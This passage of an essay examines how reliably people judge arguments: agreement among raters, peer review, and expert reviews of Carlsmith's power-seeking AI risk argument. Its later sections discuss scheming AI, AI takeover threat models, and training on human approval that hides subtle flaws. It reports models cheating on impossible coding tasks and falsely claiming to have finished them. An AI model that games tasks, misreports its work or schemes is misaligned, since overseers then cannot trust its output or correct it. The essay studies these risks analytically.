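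The example supports the thesis, because a rater who believes that an "ought" can follow from an "is" could still see that one of these objections is much better than the other. It also shows how hard it is to rule out a shared error. Premise 2 commits someone to a moral claim only if Aunt Dahlia has moral beliefs, and we learn that she does only from premise 1. A philosopher could therefore reply that neither premise is a moral claim by itself and that the counterexample survives. All three raters gave the objection to premise 2 full marks for strength, but we can't tell from their scores whether they considered this reply and rejected it or whether none of them thought of it.

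### A test with six raters

To measure agreement more carefully, Cooper and colleagues drew a random sample of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. They made their first ratings without seeing anyone else's. They then discussed their differences in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and to some extent in writing. The instructions were to change a rating only because of an argument about the critique itself, never just because others disagreed.

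The researchers measured the distance between two sets of ratings with a weighted sum of the differences on each scale:

distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Identical ratings have a distance of 0, and ratings at opposite ends of every scale have a distance of 1. (If a critique is too unclear to rate properly, only the clarity and overall scores count.)

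The raters' first ratings were on average 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's final average, depending on the rater, and their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 away. The typical final difference was about as large as a minor disagreement between two of the raters who dismissed the objection to premise 1. Those two are 0.065 apart by this measure because one gave the objection 0.20 for correctness and the other gave it 0.10 for strength.

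These figures slightly overstate how closely the raters agreed, because each person's final ratings are part of the average. Each rater's distance from the average of the other raters would be a fifth to a third larger. Raters who had not discussed a critique were also further apart. Elsewhere in the dataset, three raters differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 to 0.159 on the critiques she had also rated.

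Rereading may have helped as much as discussion. Cooper checked most of her ratings a second time before seeing anyone else's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, which left little for the meetings to improve. Part of the improvement may be due to changes in the rubric, since she made many of her first ratings under older versions. She may also have persuaded the others to move their ratings towards hers. Still, the result suggests that a referee could remove many of her own mistakes by rereading her report, which doesn't fit well with Mercier's emphasis on dialogue.

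### What the raters disagreed about

Most of the large initial disagreements arose because raters interpreted the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs. For example, raters debated what the main conclusion of one blog post was, even though its author, Caspar Oesterheld, was one of the raters. Their answer determined how central a critique of one of the post's starting assumptions was. Raters would presumably have more trouble agreeing on the conclusion of a 100-page theory.

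Some disagreements were easy to resolve. When correctness scores differed a lot, a rater had often misjudged what proportion of the claims was true. In one case, raters held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was right but still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. Participants in the experiments on political arguments found it hard to separate these two judgments. This is only one case, but it is the kind of evidence that would support the thesis.

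Discussion reduced most of the large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. Three remained large, and in one of these, each side still found the other's interpretation implausible.

Another critique addressed the claim that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, because only active interference by other people can. According to the critique, it is odd to say that someone whose government removes their legs at birth is unfree to walk around, but someone born without legs is not. The raters' overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

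The third was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it limits choice, so they may learn nothing new from the critique. Raters disagreed about how much this counts against the critique, and their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

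### The cost of reaching agreement

The meetings took 32 to 37 minutes of rater time per critique if only the four main raters attended, and 48 to 55 minutes if all six did. The raters had also made 274 first ratings, at roughly 5 to 15 minutes each for short texts, which adds 26 to 79 minutes per critique. In total, each critique took between one hour and two and a quarter hours of work, not counting the written discussion or Cooper's second check.

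At that rate, a 200-step argument that drew one objection per step would take 200 to 450 hours to evaluate, or about 5 to 11 weeks of full-time work. Few journals could ask for this much time, but it would be reasonable if a company's decision to deploy a dangerous system depended on the argument. The estimate could be too high, because raters would need to learn the argument's concepts only once. It could also be too low, because the texts in the dataset are mostly short, and the later steps of a long argument may make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

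### Raters from the same circle

Four of the six raters are coauthors of the paper, and the other two are thanked in its acknowledgements. They all seem to belong to a small community of people interested in AI safety and decision theory, and they may well share assumptions that other philosophers would question. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of raters might have changed their results. The problem is common in this kind of research. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets on the quality of arguments, found that these datasets lack diversity among raters and often include little information about who the raters were.

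Cooper and colleagues wrote some of the critiques themselves and report that their own long critiques are almost always strong. This may be true, but people who are lenient towards their own arguments would report the same thing. The raters were not shown where each critique came from, but they could often tell when an AI model had written it, and they presumably recognised their own. The researchers could easily test the evaluation advantage on conceptual arguments by comparing each person's ratings of their own critiques with other raters' scores for the same critiques, but they do not report having done this.

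Another problem is that discussion can produce a fair amount of agreement within each panel without making the panels agree with each other. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, present an experiment in which several panels scored the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

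The raters of philosophical critiques started from much closer agreement than these reviewers, and their instructions discouraged simple conformity. But an experiment with one panel can't show whether another panel would settle on the same scores. Cooper and colleagues could test this by having a separate group of academic philosophers from outside AI safety discuss and rate the same 52 critiques. If the two groups' final averages were about 0.07 apart, the standard would clearly be shared outside the first group.

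### AI systems as judges

Cooper and colleagues also asked AI models to rate the critiques. In the 52-critique test, the ratings from the best model, GPT-5, differed from the raters' final average by 0.169, while no person's first ratings differed by more than 0.127. On a separate measure of how well a model ranks critiques of the same position, GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ranking.

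Extra reasoning hardly reduced the models' ranking error. The researchers compared ten pairs of models, each with and without an extended "thinking" phase before the answer. Thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one, and never changed it by more than 0.015. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers, and that it does not carry over to conceptual questions.

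All of these models date from August 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The two models with the best rankings, GPT-5 and o3-pro, both reason before answering. Later models may agree with the human raters as closely as the raters agree with each other.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports that a model has already matched human experts in this sense on another dataset. The AI judge's ratings of argument quality correlated with those of three experts at between 0.45 and 0.47, within the range of 0.43 to 0.55 that the experts had with each other. An evaluator can meet this standard either because it is good or because the experts agree so little.

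The same researchers then trained a smaller model to write better arguments about moral dilemmas, with the model itself as the judge. The model became more consistent. When they reversed the order of the options in a hard dilemma, it changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables, which have accepted answers, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

### Two committees for the same paper

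Evaluators of whole research papers agree much less than raters of short critiques. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

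| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

In 2021, committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35% of them, so the real committees disagreed only about a third less often than expected by chance. Even this slightly overstates their agreement, because the 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers.

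For 24 papers in 2021, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. An author who saw only one set of reviews would have had no sign that the decision was in doubt.

Most of this disagreement probably wasn't about whether the papers were sound. The organisers asked the people who had overseen the reviews about the split decisions and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the overseers called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. They stood by their own committee in 45% and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. Reviewers in the planted-error experiments often missed such problems too. The organisers accepted any paper that one committee wanted unless they concluded that it had a fatal flaw, which led them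 to reject four.

The committees also had to judge originality and importance, and those judgments may depend more on taste than judging whether an objection succeeds. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the variation in the 2014 scores, after correcting for how harshly each reviewer scores, reflected opinions peculiar to individual reviewers. The raters of philosophical critiques had a narrower task and a detailed rubric, which may explain much of their closer agreement. To find out whether length also matters, researchers would have to ask people the same kind of question about short and long arguments.

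Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with a measure independent of the reviewers' opinions, the number of citations after seven years. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), but the correlation was 0.22 among rejected papers, which suggests that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. However, the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation hard to detect, and a paper can attract many citations without being right.

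Beygelzimer and colleagues report that authors in 2021 gave their own papers a median acceptance chance of about 70%, although the conference accepted only about 26%. That authors were too optimistic about how others would judge their work fits the evaluation advantage. It does not show that the two committees judged the work more accurately than authors did, since each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. Even coauthors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

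### Pairs of reviewers

Individual reviewers agree even less than committees. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. One of its measures of agreement, Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa works out to about 0.35 for the 2021 NeurIPS committees, which usually had at least three reviewers who could discuss the paper with each other and with its authors.

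Larger studies found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that journals publish small studies mainly when they find high agreement, in which case the true average is probably lower than the average across published studies. They found no significant difference between disciplines, although one might expect natural scientists to share standards more than social scientists do. Only seven of the results they compared came from the natural sciences, so they could easily have missed a difference.

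In a much larger study of grant applications, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. On a scale from 1 to 7, reviewers' scores were on average only 0.57 points from the application's mean. But a small average difference can be misleading. Most applications received similar scores, so even small differences between reviewers could change the applications' ranking. Only 18% to 29% of the variation in single reviewers' scores reflected differences between applications. The funder whose reviewers were closest together, at 0.54 points, also had the lowest of these percentages.

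The distances in the 52-critique test could be misleading in the same way if most of the critiques were obviously bad. The average overall score across the dataset is only a little above 0.3, and Cooper and colleagues say that scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 are harder to determine than scores near the ends. Before discussion, the raters also ranked critiques of the same position in nearly the same order, with ranking errors between 0.007 and 0.024. This is encouraging, though the sample was small.

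Specialists' scores differed from each other by about 15% more than general panel members' scores did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that specialists would agree more. The specialists may have noticed problems on which informed people reasonably disagree, or the funders may have sent them the more complex applications. So low agreement among specialists doesn't necessarily mean that they are worse evaluators.

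*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement between reviewers of European research grant proposals, even before they met to discuss the proposals. But Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar's view that too much agreement is a sign that editors have not chosen reviewers who are different enough.

Editors can make an average score more stable by adding reviewers. If a share *r* of the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects differences between papers, the share for the average of *n* reviewers is

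*nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Bornmann and colleagues put *r*, the correlation between reviewers' ratings, at 0.34 for journals. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the share of variation in average scores that reflects real differences between papers would rise to 0.51 with two reviewers and 0.76 with six, just above the 0.75 that researchers commonly consider good. But the formula counts everything the reviewers have in common as a real difference between papers. If all six overlook the same hidden assumption, their average score will be just as stable.

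## Alignment theory under review

Experts have publicly evaluated at least one long alignment argument premise by premise. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines, in about 50 pages, whether AI systems that seek power could permanently take control from humanity. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, asked for reviews of a draft and published twelve. Most reviewers gave their own probability for each premise, so readers can see which premises they disagreed about.

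### Six premises and one number

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and the plans take into account, fairly accurately, what the systems could do with more power over people. Each premise is a claim about what will be true by 2070 and assumes that the earlier premises are true.

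| Premise | Short name | First estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | Timelines | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build and use them | Incentives | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use | Difficulty | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great harm, for example over $1 trillion of damage | Harm | 65% |
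| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Disempowerment | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | Catastrophe | 95% |

Because each estimate assumes the earlier premises, Carlsmith can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The result is very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Adding ten percentage points to every estimate, capped at 100%, raises the result to about 13%, and subtracting ten points lowers it to 1.6%. Few people could explain why one of these premises deserves 65% rather than 75%, so two evaluators could find each other's estimates reasonable at every step and still reach results that differ by a factor of eight.

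Carlsmith called his numbers unstable and gave a range of 0.1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Ten of the twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their names. They include several academic philosophers and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published his review as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The company Good Judgment also asked 21 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, to assess the argument. The last row of the table shows their median estimates from May 2023.

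| | Timelines | Incentives | Difficulty | Harm | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
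| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

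The highest overall estimate is more than three million times the lowest. Much of that gap is due to the lowest estimate, from Thorstad, who wanted a fuller argument for the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. The other estimates still range from 0.4% to more than 77%.

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree moderately on individual premises, but their differences multiply into a large one. Kokotajlo's estimate is higher on all six premises, and the product of his estimates is 84 times as high as Aschenbrenner's. They differ by a factor of 4.75 on disempowerment, 3.1 on timelines, and less than two on each of the other four premises.

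The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, which by itself would double the estimated risk. Their lower probabilities for the last three would cut it by a factor of about 50. They evidently thought someone was quite likely to build dangerous systems, but expected people to contain the damage.

Several reviewers discussed warning shots, which are smaller accidents that alert people to a danger in time to prevent a larger one, and reached opposite conclusions. One anonymous reviewer expected warning shots to prevent most serious failures and gave the fourth premise a probability of 10%. Kokotajlo thought that useful warning shots might never come, and Soares doubted that people would respond well to them. Reading the argument more closely could not settle this disagreement, because it depends on how governments and companies would behave in a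 situation that nobody has seen.

The last premise is that a future under the control of AI systems would be a catastrophe. Whether it would be depends partly on what makes a future valuable, which no event can settle. Carlsmith regards the premise as largely a matter of ethics and was therefore less inclined to defer to the superforecasters' estimate of 40%.

All these estimates date from 2021 to 2023. The lowest ones for the first premise would probably be higher today.

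### Does the number of premises bias the answer?

Soares argued that the format of the argument had pushed Carlsmith's estimate down. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each of *n* premises about 50%, the conclusion gets about 1 in 2ⁿ (1.6% for six premises, 12.5% for three), however likely it really is. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected how Carlsmith had divided the argument.

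The same reluctance can also shift the estimate in the opposite direction. As an illustration, not his own view, Soares imagined someone who thinks humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers approach it competently. Modest-looking estimates of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. An equally cautious person could therefore estimate a low or a high risk, depending on whether they divided the route to catastrophe or the route to survival into steps.

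A reviewer who checks one premise at a time can completely miss that the premises are correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that society will handle AI badly. If it does, each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and otherwise each has a 20% chance. A reviewer who considers any premise alone will correctly give it 55%. Multiplying six of these estimates gives about 3%, but the real chance that all six premises are true is 27%. Each estimate should assume that the earlier premises are true, which raises the second to 77% and the fifth to 90%.

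Carlsmith made each estimate conditional on the earlier premises, so his method can in principle account for dependence between them. But people then have to imagine that several surprising things have already happened, and they may not adjust their estimates enough. He listed this risk and warned that adding premises tends to lower the final estimate.

The estimates give the objection some support. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Soares got 69% with six premises and 77% with three, and suspected that even 77% was too low. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, compared with their overall estimate of 1%, although medians don't have to multiply exactly to the overall figure. Most of the other reviewers gave overall estimates that match their products, presumably because they just multiplied.

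The AI researcher Rohin Shah estimated the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then raised this to about 4% because he thought he had underestimated the fourth premise. This could mean that he and Carlsmith judged the argument equally well, or that six premises lead most moderate people to a low single-digit percentage.

Eli Lifland made a related objection. He would ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody is going to release a dangerous system, because that question draws attention to how many developers there may be. If 50 developers each independently have a 5% chance of releasing one, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. People who picture one particular system going wrong can easily forget this and give the premises probabilities that are too low.

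Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state matters and that he could have emphasised it more. But he thought asking how humanity reaches a good future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people misuse AI systems that work as intended. Lifland replied that one could still ask which states would be stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith pointed out that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. His example was that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Stating this as a single premise would hide how unlikely it is. In his view, authors have to divide an argument where the uncertainties lie, and if one factor affects several premises, they should make that factor a premise. He doubted that anyone could make the argument for AI risk with fewer than about three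 premises, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be difficult, and people have to fail at it.

He had also written a three-premise version, which gave about 5% too. But he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions, so their agreement is not an independent check.

Carlsmith is right that there is no correct number of premises. A reader can still test for this bias by estimating the conclusion's probability directly, or by dividing the argument differently, and checking whether the result changes. A reader who only asked whether each premise's probability was reasonable would not run either test.

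The three reviewers who raised the problem, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Soares, also gave the three highest estimates of the risk. Perhaps they were looking for a mistake that would explain why Carlsmith's number was so low, as Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict. Or noticing the problem may have led them to give higher estimates. In either case, a panel made up only of reviewers who found 5% plausible might not have raised it.

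### Eight weeks of discussion

Mercier would expect discussion to help where reading alone had left reviewers so far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project by people who disagree. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that it had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement.

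For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

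Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

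Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since most referees spend far less than 31 hours on a paper. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader of their results noticed that the concerned group began the summary of its own view with the point that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' summary of that view left this out. Soares had made much the same point against Carlsmith. The sceptics may have understood each argument they heard without seeing why the other side thought catastrophe was the default.

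### Different priors or poor evaluation?

Such a large gap does not prove that anybody evaluated the arguments badly. Suppose everyone agreed that the arguments for AI risk had a likelihood ratio of 10. Someone who started at 0.01% would move to 0.1%, and someone who started at 3% would move to 24%. They would end up about as far apart as the two groups were, despite judging the arguments identically.

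But different evaluations of the arguments could produce the same gap. If everyone had started at 0.1%, people who found the arguments worthless would have stayed there, and people who gave them a likelihood ratio of 333 would have moved to 25%. The participants had formed their views before the project began, so the researchers could not observe how they first reacted to the arguments.

The participants' stated reasons suggest that starting assumptions mattered a lot. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned participants' median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future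 was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The two groups were much closer about the long run. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned participants gave 40%. Much of their disagreement must therefore be about timing and how severe the harm would be.

Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that these were much use for predicting the future. The sceptics have a point, since a long chain of steps can be weak even if each step is likely. But they can't apply this reasoning only to arguments for catastrophe, because it also makes survival less likely if survival depends on many steps.

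Researchers could learn more by asking both groups to rate individual objections instead of the conclusion, as Cooper and colleagues did with philosophical critiques. If the ratings largely matched, most of the disagreement would have to come from priors or from how people combine many considerations. If each group mainly found fault with objections to its own view, biased evaluation would be a more plausible explanation.

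Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens by 2100 would not help much in judging which group was right. The sceptics gave a 99.88% chance that none would happen, and the concerned participants gave 80%. If none happens, that will favour the sceptics by a ratio of only 1.25. A catastrophe would favour the concerned participants by a ratio of 167, but it might leave no survivors to compare the forecasts.

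### Research that experiments cannot check

Carlsmith returned to the problem of evaluation in his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, where he sorts research by how people can check it. For some research, they only have to check whether a number improved, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text. For what he calls normal science, including mathematics, they can use experiments or proofs. The rest is conceptual research. His main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debate, and he considers humanity's record in these areas much weaker.

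Much alignment research counts as normal science in this sense, and Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can safely take over that part first. These systems could then run many experiments on how to evaluate the conceptual part. For instance, researchers could write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes and test whether people who miss the mistakes do better with AI help. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.

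The planted-error studies show that such experiments are feasible, but it is less clear how far their results would apply to alignment theory. A method that helps physicists judge string theory might fail on arguments about what it means for an AI system to have a goal, and researchers would have no agreed answers to test it against. Carlsmith acknowledges that these experiments are harder to run in philosophy. He thinks researchers could start with narrow questions, such as whether an objection is forceful, because philosophers agree more about these than about the big questions.

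In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that normal science depends on conceptual work too. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. He thought one group had measured something other than what they believed they were measuring, apparently because they assumed that a chemical has been reabsorbed as soon as it leaves the gap between the cells. Repeating both experiments would produce the same two numbers, so somebody has to notice the hidden assumption.

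Carlsmith answered that he defines conceptual research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking that produces it. Once somebody has pointed out the assumption about nerve cells, an experiment can test it. Wentworth replied that this helps only with problems that somebody points out. He can usually verify an AI system's claim that a paper lacks an important concept, but he can't verify its claim that nothing is missing, and a human referee's approval raises the same difficulty.

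Carlsmith replied that this problem is not specific to alignment. A company that asks an AI system for better ways to build AI models also can't tell which ideas the system has missed, so companies have a commercial reason to work on the problem. Wentworth largely agreed. If that is right, this problem may not make alignment research harder to automate than other sciences, but missing something in alignment could do far more damage.

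A member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute discusses that difference in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. People learn most from trying something out directly, but this can be dangerous. A company that wants an AI system to make money can test it with imaginary money, then with real money, and learn from its losses. Alignment researchers can't release an AI system far more capable than people to see whether it turns against them. They have to rely on safer, less direct tests, usually on weaker systems.

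Those tests are less informative about the next system the more it differs from the systems tested. One reader of the note found it encouraging that AI has so far improved quickly but without sudden jumps. Gradual progress would make each test a better guide to the next system, but people would still have to judge whether the two systems were similar enough.

### Tasks that are hard to supervise

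Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI systems, each of which helps check whether the next one is safe. At every stage, people and AI systems combine their research to estimate the chance that the next system is scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if no AI system sabotages the research.

They are most worried about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. The missing standard is not enough to make a task hard to supervise. Nobody can say exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people reliably recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues name three tasks in alignment research that they consider hard to supervise:

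- Judging whether a test measures the right thing. Researchers might test a model's honesty in artificial situations, for example, and then have to decide what the results imply about its behaviour when it has real power.
- Combining evidence from studies that may share the same mistakes.
- Deciding which research to pursue and how much of it is enough.

Combining evidence can go wrong even if every study is reported accurately. In one of their examples, ten papers each give evidence that the next system is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand, and each paper has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of safety. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. But if there is still a 20% chance that the shared theory is false and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 10%,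 a hundred times higher. A referee who checked each paper separately could find nothing wrong with any of them.

This does not depend on who wrote the papers, and human researchers share theories too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons errors would be harder to find in research by AI systems.

| Reason | How it could hide errors | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest | Reasoning about how training works |
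| Alien mistakes | Reviewers do not look for mistakes that no human colleague would make | Examples, and evidence that models can tell who wrote a text |
| Correlated research | AI systems with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement means less | Reasoning, with invented examples |
| Volume | There is more research to check, with more hidden connections between papers | Reasoning, and a review of people's over-reliance on automated advice |
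| Arguments that people cannot follow | Reviewers cannot find an error in an argument they do not understand | Reasoning about future systems |

One of their examples of an alien mistake is an AI system that writes a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the file name. The model being tested could see the name and behave well as a result. A reviewer would easily spot this once someone mentioned it, but might never think to look. AI systems may also reveal that something is a test through clues in writing style that people can't detect.

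The paper contains measurements of how AI models behave. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it tried to cheat 45% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. These figures are evidence that models produce misleading work, but they don't measure whether reviewers fail to notice it. The companies noticed because they knew the tasks were impossible.

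The study of overloaded programmers by He and colleagues adds some support for the volume argument, although it does not show that more errors got through. The argument about incomprehensible research is hard to test because it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

### Arguments that survived because reviewers approved them

Of the reasons, optimisation pressure affects the evaluation advantage most directly. In the puzzle studies, nobody had tested thousands of arguments for the answer "10 cents" on other students and kept the ones that persuaded them, but training an AI system on human approval comes much closer to that.

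A simple model illustrates how this could affect a reviewer. Suppose half of an AI system's arguments are sound, 45% have an obvious flaw and 5% have a subtle flaw. Reviewers approve 90% of both the sound arguments and the subtly flawed ones, but 10% of the obviously flawed ones. After each round of training, the system produces the same mix of the three kinds as reviewers approved in the previous round.

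| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments | 50% | 83% | 90% |
| Arguments with an obvious flaw | 45% | 8% | 1% |
| Arguments with a subtle flaw | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| Share of flawed arguments that reviewers approve | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The reviewers have not become any worse, and the system's arguments have become much better on average. But an approval is now almost no evidence of whether an argument is sound. Before training, the reviewers' approvals were clearly more informative than those of the people who judged disguised syllogisms, which had a ratio of 1.7 to 1.9, but after two rounds they are clearly less informative. An experiment with arguments from an untrained system would therefore overestimate how well the same people can judge arguments from a trained one.

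Such training can help or harm overall, depending on how reviewers treat sound arguments. In this example it helps, because reviewers approve sound arguments as often as subtly flawed ones. But sound arguments can be tedious or have unwelcome conclusions. If reviewers approved only 80% of them and 95% of subtly flawed ones, about 36% of the system's arguments would be flawed after ten rounds and 76% after 20, nearly all of them subtly.

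The closest measurement so far of whether this advantage extends to long expert arguments comes from the Google DeepMind experiment on debate, in which a model learned to mislead a weaker AI judge. Human experts might be harder to mislead. Adding a critic helped in that experiment, but critics may be less effective against obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to locate.

Approval also affects which arguments human authors publish. They drop arguments that their colleagues reject, and journals publish papers that referees like. Carlsmith got comments on a draft from Soares and others. But a person gets comments on a few drafts, whereas developers can reward a model for winning approval many thousands of times. Human authors also usually have other reasons to get things right, such as curiosity or fear of embarrassment.

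Readers ordinarily rely on facts about where an argument came from. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi, partly because it would be hard for the suspect to invent. If the suspect could invent such stories effortlessly, the details would be no evidence that the alibi was true. Similarly, clear writing, careful definitions and answers to obvious objections are useful signs of a good paper, but they lose much of their value when an author can produce them equally well for a bad one.

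Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. This would show which errors people miss, but the errors an AI system hides on instruction may differ from those made by a system that has merely learned what reviewers like. Researchers could test for this by training a model to win human reviewers' approval on questions with known answers, and comparing the share of its errors that new reviewers find before and after the training. If that share fell sharply, they would know that human approval had become a poor guide to whether that model's arguments were sound, at least on questions of that kind.
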